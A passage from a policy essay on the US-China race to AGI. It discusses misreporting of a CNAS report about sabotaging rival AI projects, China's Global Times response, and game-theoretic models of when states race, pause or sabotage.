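That wording leaves out the important question of whether the United States should intervene at all. Players asked when and how to stop China may assume that stopping it is the goal. The organisers could partly correct for this by running the game many times and making the Chinese project harmless in half of the runs, without telling the players which half. If players attacked just as often in both halves, that would show they couldn't tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. The exercise should also include a Chinese team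 that can see American forces preparing.

In passages quoted by TechRadar, Stokes describes how a state could sabotage its rival's AGI systems through infiltrators or cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to cause escalation. Several news outlets nevertheless reported that CNAS had called for bombing Chinese data centres, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed the suggestion to Stokes. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

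Stokes wanted the US government to study bombing China as a last resort, including bombing before China had AGI, and a Chinese official would have reason to find that alarming. But the report did not urge the United States to bomb China, and bombing is not among the nine recommendations in its executive summary. Those include diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of progress towards AGI and programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

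The claim grew stronger as it spread. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, has an AI-generated summary that first says the report suggested military strikes and then refers to "the recommendation". An analyst in Beijing who relied on such summaries would think that an influential American institution had proposed an attack.

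The reply in Global Times shows how such planning can look from China. The newspaper treats CNAS as close to the US government because Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, helped to found it and Stokes used to work at the White House. It also notes that both countries have nuclear weapons and says the meaning of such strikes "needs no elaboration".

*Global Times* bases one of its accusations on a misleading quotation. Stokes had said that policymakers would need to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as an earlier generation did when it learned about nuclear weapons. *Global Times* quotes only the part about working backwards and calls it an admission that the aim was always to influence policy. In context, Stokes was describing how officials might come to understand a new technology.

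The commentary shows a risk of preparing for this kind of crisis in public. If the United States ran the recommended exercise and the news leaked, Beijing might take it as a rehearsal and scatter or hide its data centres. American intelligence would then know less about Chinese progress, which could make the next warning harder to judge. A secret exercise would avoid the publicity but would look worse if Chinese spies discovered it. The commentary doesn't reveal what Xi Jinping or his generals think, since a Party newspaper has its own reasons to make American analysts sound extreme.

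### When self-interest favours a pause

The recognition argument assumes that a state which sees a rival nearing a decisive lead will fear losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, adds the fear that the winner may lose control of its superintelligence, and argues that this second fear can make it rational for each state to pause out of self-interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

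In the paper's model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A pause is temporary, and one state eventually builds superintelligence. Its AI is safe if it paused, but if it raced there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so the loser gets 0 in a winner-takes-all contest. In a catastrophe both states get −*C*.

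Suppose the two states are level and the winner takes all. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. With the paper's settings for well-informed enemies, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent. If *C* is 1, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57, so the state races. If *C* is 3, racing is worth about 0.33, so the state would rather pause.

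However, the state would pause only if it expected its rival to pause too. If the rival races and *C* is 3, the state's payoff is slightly below 0 if it races and about −0.19 if it pauses. Pausing makes a reckless rival more likely to win without making that rival any safer.

The size of the gap changes these results. Let *q* be the chance that the rival wins if both states behave the same way. With these settings, a state should join its rival in a pause if *C* is at least 5.2*q* − 1. It should pause even while its rival races if *C* is at least 19.7*q* − 1. The state behind faces a larger *q*, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause.

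| Leader's chance of winning if both behave the same way | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause, depending on trust | *C* above 8.9 |
| 73 per cent | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both race or both pause, depending on trust | *C* above 4.3 |
| 88 per cent | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: only the leader pauses | *C* above 3.6 |
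| 95 per cent | Never | Below 3.9: only the leader pauses | *C* above 3.9 |

A state with a large lead can be careful and still expect to win, so it pauses even if *C* is low. The follower becomes harder to persuade as the gap grows, because cutting corners is its best hope of winning. When the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the lowest *C* at which the follower will join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.9. The follower resembles the desperate state in the recognition argument, except that it responds with reckless research instead of an attack.

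A smaller prize makes a pause easier, because the loser keeps some of the benefits and so has less reason to take risks to win. If *W* is 0.7 and the two states are level, each will join a pause once *C* reaches about 0.8.

### Which loss a government fears more

In a winner-takes-all race, *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat, relative to how much worse defeat would be than victory. If *C* is 2, the first difference is twice the second. A government that believed a rival's superintelligence would destroy it might regard defeat as no better than a catastrophe. Its *C* would then be close to 0, and it would never pause when it was behind.

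The paper and the recognition argument can therefore both be right about different governments. Chinese leaders could have good reason to pause if they expected defeat to mean lost markets and an uncomfortable dependence on Washington. If they expected it to mean the end of the Chinese state, the third premise of the recognition argument would hold and they would have much less reason to pause. When the leading state has a 95 per cent chance of winning, a trailing state that joins the model's mutual pause accepts a safe but almost certain defeat.

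The paper argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. It also cites Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. More importantly, *C* depends on a comparison, so it may not rise at all if leaders become more afraid of both losing control of AI and a rival winning.

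### What changes when states can attack

The paper shows that self-interest may favour a pause, but not that it favours a peaceful one, because the states in its model can't attack each other. The fear that makes a state willing to pause also gives it a reason to stop a rival by force, since a rival's catastrophe would harm both states. Suppose the two states are level, both are racing, and one could use sabotage to bring about a mutual pause. By the model's figures, the pause would be worth about 0.53 more to the saboteur than the race if *C* were 3, and about 1.28 more if *C* were 8. Greater fear of AI would therefore make the sabotage more attractive.

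RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a race in which the United States and China can sabotage each other, and reaches a much bleaker result. In its first game, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both do. The author then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Repeated play doesn't help the two states cooperate, although it often does in other games because players can punish each other for cheating.

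The two papers don't really contradict each other, because they give states different choices. A game can't end in war if its players can only race or pause, and it will end in sabotage if sabotage always leaves the saboteur better off. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, describes its model as a neutral way to compare strategies. The model's results depend on the benefits and risks that states perceive when they decide whether to speed up. Such models help show which assumptions matter, but a government can't use them to predict what a rival will do unless it knows what the rival believes.

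### Models in which everyone knows the gap

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, both states know exactly how far apart they are and put the same value on a catastrophe, but they are less sure who will win. The paper describes this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, although in its equations one of the states always builds it. The harder the winner is to predict, the less a state gains by cutting corners. Two evenly matched states will join a pause at a *C* of 1.6, and doubling the uncertainty about who will win lowers that threshold to about 0.8.

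The paper suggests that uncertainty about the gap itself would also make a pause more stable, though it doesn't test this. It draws on an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress increases the danger. If that is right, better situational awareness could make a race worse, whereas Sarah Kreps hopes greater openness would have the opposite effect.

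However, a government that is confident and wrong behaves differently from one that knows it is uncertain. Suppose *C* is 3.3 and the leader's actual chance of winning is 73 per cent. Both states would then be willing to pause if each trusted the other. But the follower's intelligence service overestimates the lead and puts the leader's chance at 95 per cent. The follower will now pause only if *C* is at least 3.9, so it races. The leader would pause against a racing rival only if *C* were at least 4.3, so it races too.
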